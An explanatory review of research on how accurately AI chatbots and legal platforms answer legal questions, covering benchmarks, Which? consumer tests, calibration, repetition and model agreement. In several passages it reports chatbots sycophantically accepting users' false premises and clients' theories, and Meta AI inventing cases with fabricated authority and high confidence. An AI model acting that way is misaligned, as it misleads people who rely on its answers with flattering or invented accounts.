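*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 413 research questions that practicing American lawyers wrote and reviewed. All four authors work for Vals AI. Each question has a list of about nine items on average, all of which the lawyers considered necessary for a correct answer. An answer also fails entirely if it includes an invalid link to a source.

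The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the first 13 models, with 85.4% under partial credit and 42.9% under all-pass scoring. Without any tools, its all-pass score fell to 8.7%. Newer models have since overtaken it. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in the public ranking, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with 55.8%, or 116 of the 208 questions in the private test set. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each got one fewer question right.

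Many of the failures were serious. The first 13 models missed at least one of the most important items, such as the central legal conclusion, in 29.5% of their answers. In another 4.3%, they met every item on the list and failed only because a link was invalid or didn't lead to the named source.

Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions, than on other questions. Every model also did worse on family law, the area in which many people most need help. The models in the November ranking averaged 48.8% on health law and 15.9% on family law. The best model passed only 10 of the 22 family law questions.

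GPT-5.4 marked all the answers. This calls for caution, because GPT-4o gave high marks to failing judgments in the Polish exam study, but checking answers against a specific list is easier than grading an essay. When Drozdov and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's marks with those of three lawyers, the model agreed with the majority on 87.4% of the items, slightly more often than the lawyers agreed with one another.

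The ranking includes no commercial platforms, but the test is still relevant to whether one is worth paying for. The fall from 42.9% to 8.7% shows how much a model gains from looking things up in free public sources. A subscription database's citator and editors' notes might improve results further or add little, but the test can't show which because no model had access to such a database.

Paying more for the model itself improved results surprisingly little. Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost 59 cents per question and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06, but they passed the same number of questions. Using a model labeled as legal didn't help much either. GLM Legal scored 41.8%, slightly below the 45.2% scored by GLM 5.3 Flash, a general model from the same family.

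Vals AI has a commercial interest here as well, since it sells licenses to 200 of the other questions.

### Tests from companies that sell legal AI

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released its own test in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks that imitate a partner's requests to a junior lawyer. Each task comes with a closed set of client files. In one task, a company is buying a fictional software firm for $458 million, and the model must find which of the firm's contracts a change of ownership would affect. Harvey's staff planted nine legal issues in the files, and the grader's list has 57 items.

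Later that month, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported Harvey's first results, in which the best model completed 7.1% of tasks. By November 19, Gemini 4 Argon had scored 27.1% in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (Vals AI, 2026), a separate run of Harvey's test. Some of the rise may come from repairs to the test, because Harvey had removed 17 items that no model could meet and Vals AI had fixed several technical faults. The top score was 14.2% when Artificial Analysis, another testing company, first ran its own version.

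Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual items. The public tasks have about 60 items each, so it would have completed only about 10% of tasks if its misses had been spread at random. It completed more because its misses were concentrated in some tasks.

Harvey argues that a report on a deal that finds eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete", because a missed risk could change the price. This is reasonable for a $458 million purchase. But Harvey's lists also cover things like severity ratings and formatting, so a memo can fail for reasons that wouldn't matter to a client. Harvey also benefits if law firms believe that general models can't do the work unaided. In its post on the first results, it concludes that the strongest systems will have to combine several models.

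The test involves reading files without internet access, which is quite different from answering a legal question. Claude Fable 5.2 completed only 5% of the tasks, although it came second of 33 models at answering questions about Thai law from memory.

Thomson Reuters has its own test, CoCoBench. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the company's vice president for the reliability of that product. Thomson Reuters is right that a test should resemble real work, but it chose the tasks and sells the product. Buyers would need an outside test that includes competitors to know whether CoCounsel Legal is better than the alternatives.

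### Law professors judging without names

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by university researchers with no product to sell. Sixteen US law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind that students ask in a contracts course, and both the professors and AI models answered them. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from a model.

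Law professors preferred the model's answer 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues'. According to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, "harmful" meant bad for a student's learning. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, both general products that were no longer new when the study appeared.

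The study is strong evidence that a general model can explain a well-known area of American law to the satisfaction of experts. But textbooks cover contract law widely, and models tend to be better at explaining concepts than at naming the right provision. The professors gave short answers to students, without having to sort out a client's facts or work out a deadline. They also judged which answer was better, so the model's answer could win and still contain errors. The study doesn't show whether a tenant should trust a chatbot about a deposit, and it included no professional platform.

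### What is missing outside the United States

Every platform test described here used questions about US law, so none shows how well a platform answers questions about the law of the United Kingdom, an EU country, Australia, Canada or India.

Studies from other countries have mostly tested general models. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), for example, five Advocates-on-Record, lawyers certified to file cases in India's Supreme Court, marked exam answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models against those of the top human candidate, without knowing which were which. Researchers could easily add a professional platform to a test like this if its owner allowed it. The most useful version would put the same local questions to a platform and to a chatbot with web search in the same week, and have local lawyers check every citation.

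It is hard to predict how well the American results would apply in other countries. Models contain less information about the law of smaller jurisdictions, so a good local database could help more in Sydney than in Los Angeles. But a platform with few local sources might perform like Ask Practical Law AI, which gave incomplete answers to 62% of a set of questions that its guides mostly didn't cover. Before paying for a product, a lawyer outside the United States should ask the vendor which local statutes and cases the database holds, and test it on questions with known answers.

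### What the extra price buys

The clearest benefit of a professional platform is better sources. The six-point lead in the 2025 study is modest, but it matters to lawyers because courts have punished some of them for citing cases that don't exist. A platform also links to the full text of the case and its citator record. Dahn defended Westlaw on this basis, arguing that a lawyer who uses the references and KeyCite can usually spot a wrong answer quickly.

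That only helps if someone does the checking, which takes time. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) mentions that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without getting definite measurements, because checking the output made any time savings hard to measure.

There is little evidence that professional platforms, which cost more than chatbots, give more accurate answers. ChatGPT matched three legal products in 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since then. The largest platforms may be better than those three products, but their owners have not shown this in an open comparison with a current chatbot.

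A professional platform would probably be a poor purchase for a tenant with one dispute, even if it were easy to get. Its main advantage is the quality of its citations, but to use them the tenant has to read statutes and cases well enough to notice when they don't support the answer. The deposit rules that most tenants need are already on free government websites.

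## Tests of the chatbots that consumers use

A tenant with a dispute will most likely ask a free chatbot or read the summary at the top of a Google search. Most of the studies described so far reached the models through programming interfaces, and only a few tests have put everyday questions to the products the public uses. The British consumer group Which? reported the best-known test in a press release, *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. The test found many mistakes, but its scores are easy to misread.

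### Forty questions for six tools

In September 2025, Which? asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) the same 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. The researchers used a UK internet address and a clean browser each time. Google showed an overview for only 28 of the questions, which brought the total to 228 answers. Which?'s experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers.

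| Tool | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% |
| Gemini | 69% |
| Copilot | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 64% |
| Meta AI | 55% |

Each score combines marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which covers things like a clear warning to see a professional. The scores are therefore not accuracy rates. If the five marks counted equally, a tool with 50% for accuracy and 75% for each of the others would score 70% overall. The Star's *'Glaring errors': You still can't trust any AI answer, research shows* (2026) reported the results, with slightly different figures, as percentages of "correct answers".

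Which? published no separate figure for its legal questions, so the scores don't show how accurate each tool was on law. *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin's fuller account, adds only that AI Overviews did better than Gemini on law and health, and worse on money and consumer rights. Each tool answered each question just once. Since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day, the three-point gap between Perplexity and Copilot may well be due to chance.

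### What the legal errors could cost

One test question was "What are my rights if broadband speeds are below promised?" In the UK, customers can leave without a penalty if their provider has signed a voluntary code run by Ofcom, the communications regulator, and fails to deliver the promised speed. ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI all missed that some providers haven't signed. AI Overviews and Meta AI also suggested that customers could leave any contract free of charge. A customer whose provider hasn't signed could follow that advice and be charged for leaving early.

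Another question was about a builder who does a bad job or keeps a deposit. Gemini advised withholding money. Which? advises against this because it can leave the dispute in deadlock and may put the customer in breach of contract, which would weaken their position in court. Gemini also didn't suggest getting legal advice before going to the small claims court. This was poor advice more than a false statement of law, so a reader who checked the relevant statute might not have noticed the problem.

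The tools overstated passengers' rights in some answers about flights and understated them in others. Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. A passenger who relied on this, gave up on a delayed flight and bought another ticket might never get the money back. Meta AI gave the wrong waiting times and amounts for compensation. According to Laughlin, all the tools suggested that passengers get compensation only if the disruption was the airline's fault. To avoid paying, the airline has to prove that "extraordinary circumstances" caused the disruption, and it may still owe money if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time. A passenger who believed the tools might drop a valid claim if the airline blamed something else.

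Which? also put a deliberate mistake in one of the money questions: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings or investment account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the £25,000 figure and gave advice on investing it, which could have led the user to pay in £5,000 too much and break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. Although Meta AI came last overall, it also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

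Each of the four subject areas included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording, but Which? describes the results for only one of these questions, and it is not the legal one. Laughlin does report that the tools often overlooked differences between the parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions.

### Trust in the answers, and the companies' replies

Which? also commissioned an online survey of 4,189 UK adults, of whom 51% said they used AI to search the web. Of these, 47% trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. A third of respondents thought that AI draws on authoritative sources. Twelve per cent said they always or often relied on it for legal advice.

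The companies mostly replied that users should check the answers. Google said that Gemini reminds people to do so and recommends a professional for legal, medical and financial matters. The answer about the builder didn't do this, however, and Laughlin found that the tools advised seeing a professional surprisingly rarely. Microsoft pointed to Copilot's links to its sources. OpenAI recommended using ChatGPT's built-in search tool and said that its latest default model, GPT-5, was its most accurate yet. Meta didn't comment and Perplexity gave no substantive reply.

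OpenAI's point about search is reasonable, since retrieval usually helps. But Which? notes that search options are often off by default, and people who don't know the difference between memory and search are unlikely to turn them on. The Which? results are good evidence that popular products gave ordinary users risky legal answers in September 2025, but the underlying models have changed a great deal since, so the results don't show how often the same products do so now.

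### A later test with a separate mark for accuracy

In 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance and published the mark for each criterion. The test wasn't about law, although many legal rules govern taxes and pensions.

| Tool | Accuracy | Ethical responsibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 66% | 60% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 60% | 63% |
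| ChatGPT | 58% | 54% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 47% | 60% |

Each tool's accuracy score was within two points of its overall score, so combining accuracy with other criteria made little difference in this test. But each answer got an accuracy mark out of 20, so ChatGPT's 58% isn't the share of its answers that were right.

Perplexity fell from first place in the earlier test to joint last. The questions were different and the tools had changed, so the fall is only weak evidence that Perplexity got worse. But it suggests that nobody should choose a chatbot for a legal problem because it once ranked first in a test like this. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and the sample is small.

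Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and ChatGPT referred the researchers to a pensions service that no longer exists. When a question about travel insurance for existing medical conditions didn't mention the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers ask about medical history from the previous 60 to 180 days. UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who declared only recent conditions could be left without cover.

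Even if consumer apps know roughly where their users are, that didn't prevent several free ones from giving British researchers American information.

### How people without a lawyer ask questions

A tester who asks about broadband in one clear sentence makes the chatbot's task easier. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks have the same weakness to a much greater degree, because a legal expert has already selected the relevant facts and put them in order. That selection is a large part of a lawyer's work, and people without a lawyer have to do it themselves.

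The first of their two premises is that people without lawyers describe their problems differently. In a survey of American federal courts, judges and clerks reported that self-represented litigants left out important facts or buried them in long stories. In an experiment with a mock online court, retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated laypeople's claims lower than lawyers' versions of the same facts, though there were exceptions in both directions. Laypeople also use everyday words for legal concepts and bring mistaken ideas about the law.

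The other premise is that models do worse in these conditions. They can overlook a fact in the middle of a long text, and they often answer when they should say that they don't have enough information. Lou and Shin cite research in which extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer in such cases. They conclude that a benchmark score measures how well a model can do with a lawyer's help, and that scores could rise while results for everyone else stay the same or even get worse.

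There is good evidence that consumers leave out important facts when they ask chatbots for legal help. Stanford students (2024) asked American adults to imagine coming home to an eviction notice and to get help from a chatbot. One beginner typed only "renters rights", while a more experienced user wrote, "What are my rights in the state of Florida for eviction?" On average, people entered fewer than two prompts, so the chatbot had little chance to collect the missing facts. Those interviews took place in 2023, but JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reproduces more recent prompts from real users, including their typing errors.

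Even tests based on real problems, such as the comparison of Los Angeles, London and Sydney that used Reddit posts, tend to tidy those problems up.

Lou and Shin's own experiment adds little support for the second premise. They gave 100 multiple-choice law exam questions to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. In some versions they added a typo every two, three or four words, and in others they put sentences about beautiful scenery around or inside the question. Accuracy generally fell, but more typos did not always lower it further, and the models' ranking changed.

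The experiment's typing errors and irrelevant details were unrealistic, because few people make an error every four words and a tenant is more likely to add irrelevant details about the landlord than about the scenery. The exam questions still contained every fact needed and four possible answers, so the experiment did not test the effects of omitted facts or mistaken beliefs, which are probably the most harmful problems. Lou and Shin present it as a starting point and say that they don't want to draw substantive conclusions from it. The models tested were also weak by 2026 standards.

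Which?'s results only partly support the argument. ChatGPT and Copilot built on the user's mistake about the ISA allowance, as Lou and Shin would expect, but three other tools corrected it. The broadband question left out the provider's name, which a customer wouldn't know was important. A lawyer would have asked for it, and a careful chatbot could at least have said that the answer depended on the provider. But a better question would not have prevented the error about flight compensation, because the question was already clear and no missing fact explains why all the tools got the rule wrong.

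Chatbots can also ask for missing information. When Which? asked in its finance test how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google asked only about salary. However, income is a much more obvious thing to ask about than the number of beds in a Sydney boarding house. To measure the gap that Lou and Shin describe, researchers would have to give a current chatbot the same problem twice, once as a client would first describe it and once as a lawyer would write it up.

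### What lawyers found in longer conversations

The closest thing to a test of consumer chatbots is an American study, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 65 court cases about people who had given legal help without a licence. They rewrote the situation of each person who had received that help as a first-person story with three requests, such as drafting a document or recommending what to do next. They gave these to 23 models, including the free default and the best paid model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They accessed the commercial models through programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps, which might behave somewhat differently.

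The main figure is that 58.4% of responses gave what a court would treat as legal advice rather than general information. This isn't an error rate, and a high figure isn't necessarily bad for the user. Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's, but that doesn't show which model's users would have been better off.

Four lawyers each read ten chatbot conversations about immigration, foreclosure or personal injury. All four found that the chatbots didn't ask for facts they needed. When the case was a car accident, for example, two chatbots didn't ask about neurological injuries. The lawyer who pointed this out said that clients tend to mention broken bones and leave out the rest.

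The chatbots also accepted the user's description of the problem. When a homeowner asked how to stop a forced sale, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy, which would halt the sale. The reviewing lawyer said the most important thing was to understand the homeowner's finances, because selling privately for a higher price might be better. The chatbots' advice may have been legally correct, but it answered a narrower question than the homeowner needed to ask. A benchmark with a fixed question and a reference answer would probably miss this.

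Other advice was risky. One model recommended threatening an insurer with a complaint to the state regulator, which the reviewer said might count as extortion. Two models gave incomplete lists of the documents needed for an immigration application, so the authorities could reject or eventually refuse an application that relied on them.

The review has clear limits. The lawyers could see the researchers' labels and knew they were reading chatbots' answers, and some of the models were old. The review didn't compare the conversations with what a busy legal aid lawyer would have said, or with what people manage without help. The criticisms also conflict. The immigration lawyer objected when one chatbot asked about overstayed visas and past arrests, because a chatbot can't offer a lawyer's confidentiality. But an immigration adviser might well need these facts, so a chatbot could also be criticized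 for not asking.

Escher and colleagues also found that the models referred users to a lawyer or a legal aid organization in 81% of responses, but OpenAI's chat-latest model did so in only 38.8%. For 22 of the 23 models, referrals became less common after the first reply, typically by about 13 percentage points. A test of only the first reply will therefore make chatbots seem more cautious than they are in a longer conversation. Newer models referred users less often, but that trend was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

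### Asking a chatbot to choose a lawyer

People who are told by a chatbot to see a lawyer may ask the same chatbot to recommend one. In September 2026, the charity Blind Justice UK warned against this (So, 2026, *UK justice charity warns against taking AI’s advice on law firms*). The charity's founder, Edward Romain, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the top solicitors in Doncaster for conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling property. The top recommendation from all three was a firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had penalized.

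For Maidenhead, Claude suggested a firm that the SRA had forced to close seven months earlier. Romain also asked whether a particular firm in Norwich was a good choice, and none of the chatbots mentioned that the firm had been fined for failing to replace clients' money. House buyers would want to know this because they pass large sums through their solicitor.

The chatbots had relied on Google listings and review sites, some of which display "SRA-regulated" as if it were a mark of quality. They provided disciplinary history when Romain asked for it directly, but a person would have to know to ask. Blind Justice UK wants the SRA to publish its sanctions in a form that software can read, and to stop removing decisions from its website after three years.

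Three searches in three English towns can't show how often chatbots recommend such firms, and an ordinary web search might have produced the same names. But the result weakens the companies' standard reply to criticism, that people should consult a professional.

### Consumer legal tools

Independent accuracy tests of consumer legal tools are hard to find, though one may exist for a particular product. A person deciding whether to pay for such a tool therefore has even less evidence to rely on than a lawyer choosing a professional platform.

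In a 2026 announcement, the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, reported that standards designed for consumer legal AI are "almost entirely absent". In its survey of 1,000 adults, people considered a minimum guarantee of accuracy one of the essential protections. According to the Board's *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), companies have worked out their own approaches from related rules, professional instinct and trial and error.

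The Solicitors Regulation Authority has authorized Garfield.Law, an AI-based law firm that helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Unlike ChatGPT users, its clients are dealing with a regulated firm, but the authorization doesn't measure how often the software is right.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the British government's public chatbot, which answers only from official guidance, rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. The standard was fairly strict, since an answer that covered only part of a question could count as inaccurate. This suggests that a tool with a small, well-kept set of sources can do well on the subjects it covers. But the government tested its own product, and a chatbot that explains official rules may not help a tenant much when the landlord disputes the facts.

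The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 general models on more than 22,000 questions about British government services. It concluded that the models could answer such questions, but that large variations in quality undermined trust. The ODI generated the questions from government web pages, so they were probably much neater than what people type.

An independent test of consumer legal tools would not be hard to design. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a set of 2,000 questions about renting in New South Wales, 740 of them on rent, bonds and charges. Two legal experts assess the answers to 300 questions that the developers don't use to build the system. They mark accuracy separately from whether the sources support the answer, and a clear, well-meant answer gets no extra credit for accuracy. Testers could put the same questions, preferably rewritten by a few tenants, to a general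 chatbot and a paid legal tool.

Comparable tests by consumer groups outside Britain are also hard to find, and the British ones are recent. *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice* (Ryan and Hardie, 2024) describes a test of four early chatbots on six questions from the Open University's free law clinic. The first answers were often based on American law, and some relied on English divorce rules that Parliament had replaced in 2022.

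## Whether a confident answer is more likely to be right

A tenant who asks a chatbot about a deposit usually can't judge the law in the answer, so they have to rely on other signs: whether the answer addresses their exact question, whether the chatbot says it is certain, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and whether another chatbot agrees. Researchers have found that most of these signs are less reliable than they seem. Getting the same answer again is probably the most useful sign, but a model can repeat a mistake.

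### Answers that address the question

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* scored 15 models' written answers to 737 questions, 11,055 answers in all, for relevance and correctness. A marking model rated relevance by how directly each answer addressed the question, whether or not the answer was true. The correlation between relevance and correctness was 0.08, where 1 means both scores rank the answers in the same order and 0 means the scores are unrelated. For individual models, the correlation averaged 0.10 and never exceeded 0.25.

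Part of the explanation is that nearly all the answers were on topic, so relevance can't separate good answers from bad ones. The models' average relevance scores ranged only from 0.73 to 0.82. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest relevance score, 0.82, but scored only 0.34 for correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.76 for relevance and 0.45 for correctness.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that a fluent answer is no more likely to be correct. This goes a little beyond their data, because a clumsy answer can be relevant too. They did measure how hard the prose was to read, and found no clear link with correctness after adjusting for length. Longer answers scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.21), probably because they included more of the points in the expert's answer. Length gives a reader little reassurance, though, because a longer answer also has more room for a false statement.

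Technical language is also a poor sign that an answer is right, because the models wrote dense legal prose even where experts answered more plainly. On the simplest written questions, the experts' answers averaged 52.5 on a reading-ease scale, where higher is easier, and the models' answers averaged 42.8. On the most complex questions, the two were almost equal.

### What calibration means

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 legal questions, each with a stated confidence of 90%. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of the answers will be right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

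Real models give different levels of confidence, so researchers group answers by confidence level and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 50 right, a gap of 10 points. The average over both groups is 20 points, or 0.20. This average is called the expected calibration error, and a perfect score is 0.

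A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reader find the wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect calibration score by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time would attach 60% confidence to right and wrong answers alike.

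In their 2024 study of American court cases, Dahl and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident, and more so on complex tasks and on cases from lower courts. GPT-4 hallucinated least but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

Instead of asking the models how sure they were, the researchers drew ten extra answers to each question and counted how many matched the model's main answer, so seven matches meant 70% confidence. The study then measured the gap between how often an answer recurred and how often it was right. LLRX summarizes the study as finding no correlation between a model's expressed confidence and its accuracy, which is not what it measured.

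Mathematically adjusting Llama 2's confidence scores afterwards cut its calibration error from 0.421 to 0.035. The adjustment pushed all the scores below 30%, so they were well calibrated but none indicated high confidence.

### Stated certainty on legal questions

A more recent paper, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), used 60 scenarios in Indian contract law to test three products that the public uses: ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the free version of Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Each product had to give a verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

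| Product | Right | Wrong | Wrong with a confidence of 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

A reader who distrusted every answer with a score below 9 would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's fourteen and none of Meta AI's nineteen. John and colleagues don't report how many correct answers this reader would also have distrusted.

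In one scenario, a seller broke a contract and the buyer immediately paid someone else to complete the deal. Indian law requires at least 30 days' written notice before a buyer can recover that cost. Perplexity invented a seven-day period. Another scenario depended on whether a 2018 amendment applied to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court had ruled on this in 2022 but recalled the ruling in 2024, which left the point uncertain. Meta AI treated it as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10.

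After the last scenario, Meta AI made up 30 more cases without being asked and decided them, citing invented legal authority and giving high confidence scores. A model generates a confidence score as text, like the rest of its answer, and can produce one as easily for an imaginary case as for a real one.

Each product had instructions to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised the scores. John and colleagues say their figures aren't a formal measure of calibration. The products have also changed since the test in early 2026. Still, the scores gave no warning of most of the errors, and an ordinary user of Meta AI would have had no warning of any.

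Research on other subjects suggests that a model's stated confidence gives some indication of whether its answer is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence matched correctness more closely in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, than in other models. On one set of easy questions, the models were underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 80.5% and 92.0% of answers correct. But overconfidence grew as the questions became harder, when readers most need a warning.

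ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 leading models on 200 questions, including some that nobody could answer. They used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated confidence and the result. A wrong answer costs 0.81 if the model was 90% sure and 0.25 if it was 50% sure. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence would have done.

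The problem may lie partly in how models report confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal numbers that was a good guide to whether an answer was right, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to that pattern. When the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to match the pattern, calibration error fell to between a quarter and a seventh of its original level. Developers might be able to build this adjustment into a chatbot, but users can't make it themselves because they have no access to the internal numbers.

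All of these newer studies concern confidence expressed as a number. They don't show how much a reader should trust a phrase like "you are clearly entitled to your deposit", which is the kind of certainty a tenant usually sees.

### Getting the same answer again

In *Place Matters*, Curran and colleagues asked three models every question ten times. They grouped the most common responses by how many times each appeared, from one to ten, and compared the groups' error rates. Responses that appeared more often tended to be wrong less often, with a correlation of -0.89 for the three models together. The correlation was -0.93 for Gemini and -0.88 for Claude, but only -0.60 for GPT-4o, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

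The figure of -0.89 overstates how reliable a test repetition is. It compares the average error rates of whole groups, so it doesn't show how well repetition predicts whether a particular answer is right. It also reflects only how the groups rank by error rate. The correlation would be a perfect -1 even if the error rate fell steadily from 60% for responses that appeared once to only 50% for responses that appeared ten times.

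The researchers counted two responses as the same only if every word matched. They also set the models to choose the most likely words each time, which keeps responses as uniform as possible. Consumer chatbots usually allow more variation, so a tenant who asks twice will rarely see identical text and has to compare what the answers mean. The study didn't test how well such comparisons work.

A model repeats an answer when its training has made that answer much more likely than the alternatives, whether or not it is correct. Often the answer is likely because the training text gave the right answer many times. But if a legislature changed a rule last year, the old version may appear on thousands of pages and the new one on a handful, and the model may give the old rule every time.

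Recent models repeat their mistakes. When Feng asked two models for each Medicaid income limit twice, both often gave the same wrong figure both times. Dahl and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier. They measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answers, and all four of their models were more consistent than their accuracy justified.

An answer that changes is therefore a more useful sign than a consistent one. If a chatbot answers 14 days in one conversation and 21 in another, given the same home and facts, at least one answer is wrong.

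### When several models agree

Asking several chatbots and taking the most popular answer can be less accurate than relying on one. On the 305 Colombian multiple-choice questions, a vote among all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The vote did worse even though at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time.

Voting works well if models make their mistakes independently. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

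0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90%. If all three get the same questions wrong and choose the same wrong answer, the vote is right 80% of the time, and two of the models have added nothing.

The Colombian results were much closer to the second case. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, even though each question had three wrong options. Manrique and colleagues don't say whether this average includes questions that only one model missed, which would raise it. But the vote also shows how much the models' errors overlapped. The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average, and if their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

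In the study by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote among the 15 models scored almost ten points higher than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. It didn't beat the best model, and they conclude that voting doesn't help. Someone with a weak chatbot would have gained from consulting the others, but would have gained more by switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weaker models could outvote the stronger ones, and the study doesn't report a vote among only the best few.

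Models probably share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text, including the same outdated pages. They also tended to choose a more specific, plausible-sounding option when the correct one was "none of the above" or "both".

Chatbots from different companies may not give independent opinions. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini 3.1 Pro's than like those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same company as Opus. Some of that similarity is harmless, since two strong models will agree whenever both are right.

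Models agree much less when they have to cite a provision. In Curran and colleagues' study, all three models named the same law for a problem about 40% of the time, but the same provision only 8%. Different provisions can both be relevant, so not every disagreement means an error. The study doesn't report whether the provisions that all three models named were more often correct. They might be, because independent guesses at an article number would rarely match, whereas models choosing among four options often pick the same one.

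### Questions that suggest their own answer

People also tend to trust an answer that confirms what they already thought. This is a poor test of accuracy because the wording of the question may have produced the agreement through sycophancy.

The clearest experiments concern general facts. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked models the same questions with no opinion, a correct opinion or an incorrect opinion added, and worded the opinion in 21 ways. Models followed the opinion most when the wording presented it as shared, as in "we think", and least when the wording attributed it to another AI. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that six models agreed more with a position when the wording encouraged them to. The effect was larger for preference judgments than for moral ones, probably because preferences have less clear answers. Many legal questions, such as whether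 a landlord acted reasonably, also lack clear answers.

Legal experiments have mostly used questions with false premises. Dahl and colleagues asked models about dissents that judges never wrote, and asked when the US Supreme Court had overruled cases it never overruled. Any year given in response to the second kind of question counted as a hallucination, and the models did worse on these questions than on the invented dissents. According to LLRX, Anna Guo and Arthur Souza Rodrigues tested six tools in 2024 with leading questions that assumed nonexistent obligations. Most of the tools reinforced the error, and only specialized ones correctly answered that the obligations didn't exist.

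A person can mislead a model in conversation without asking an obviously leading question. Zhang and colleagues had 26 models interview simulated clients based on real Chinese and American court cases. Each client described the case as one party had believed it, while the graders also had the court's findings. The two versions conflicted on about 69% of the facts. A model could ask up to ten questions before writing a legal memo, and a good model would have used them to test the client's account.

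Models often adopted the client's theory and produced legal arguments to support it. In one example, a client thought an agreement was invalid. The model accepted this, asked questions that invited the client to confirm it, and included the unsupported conclusion in its memo.

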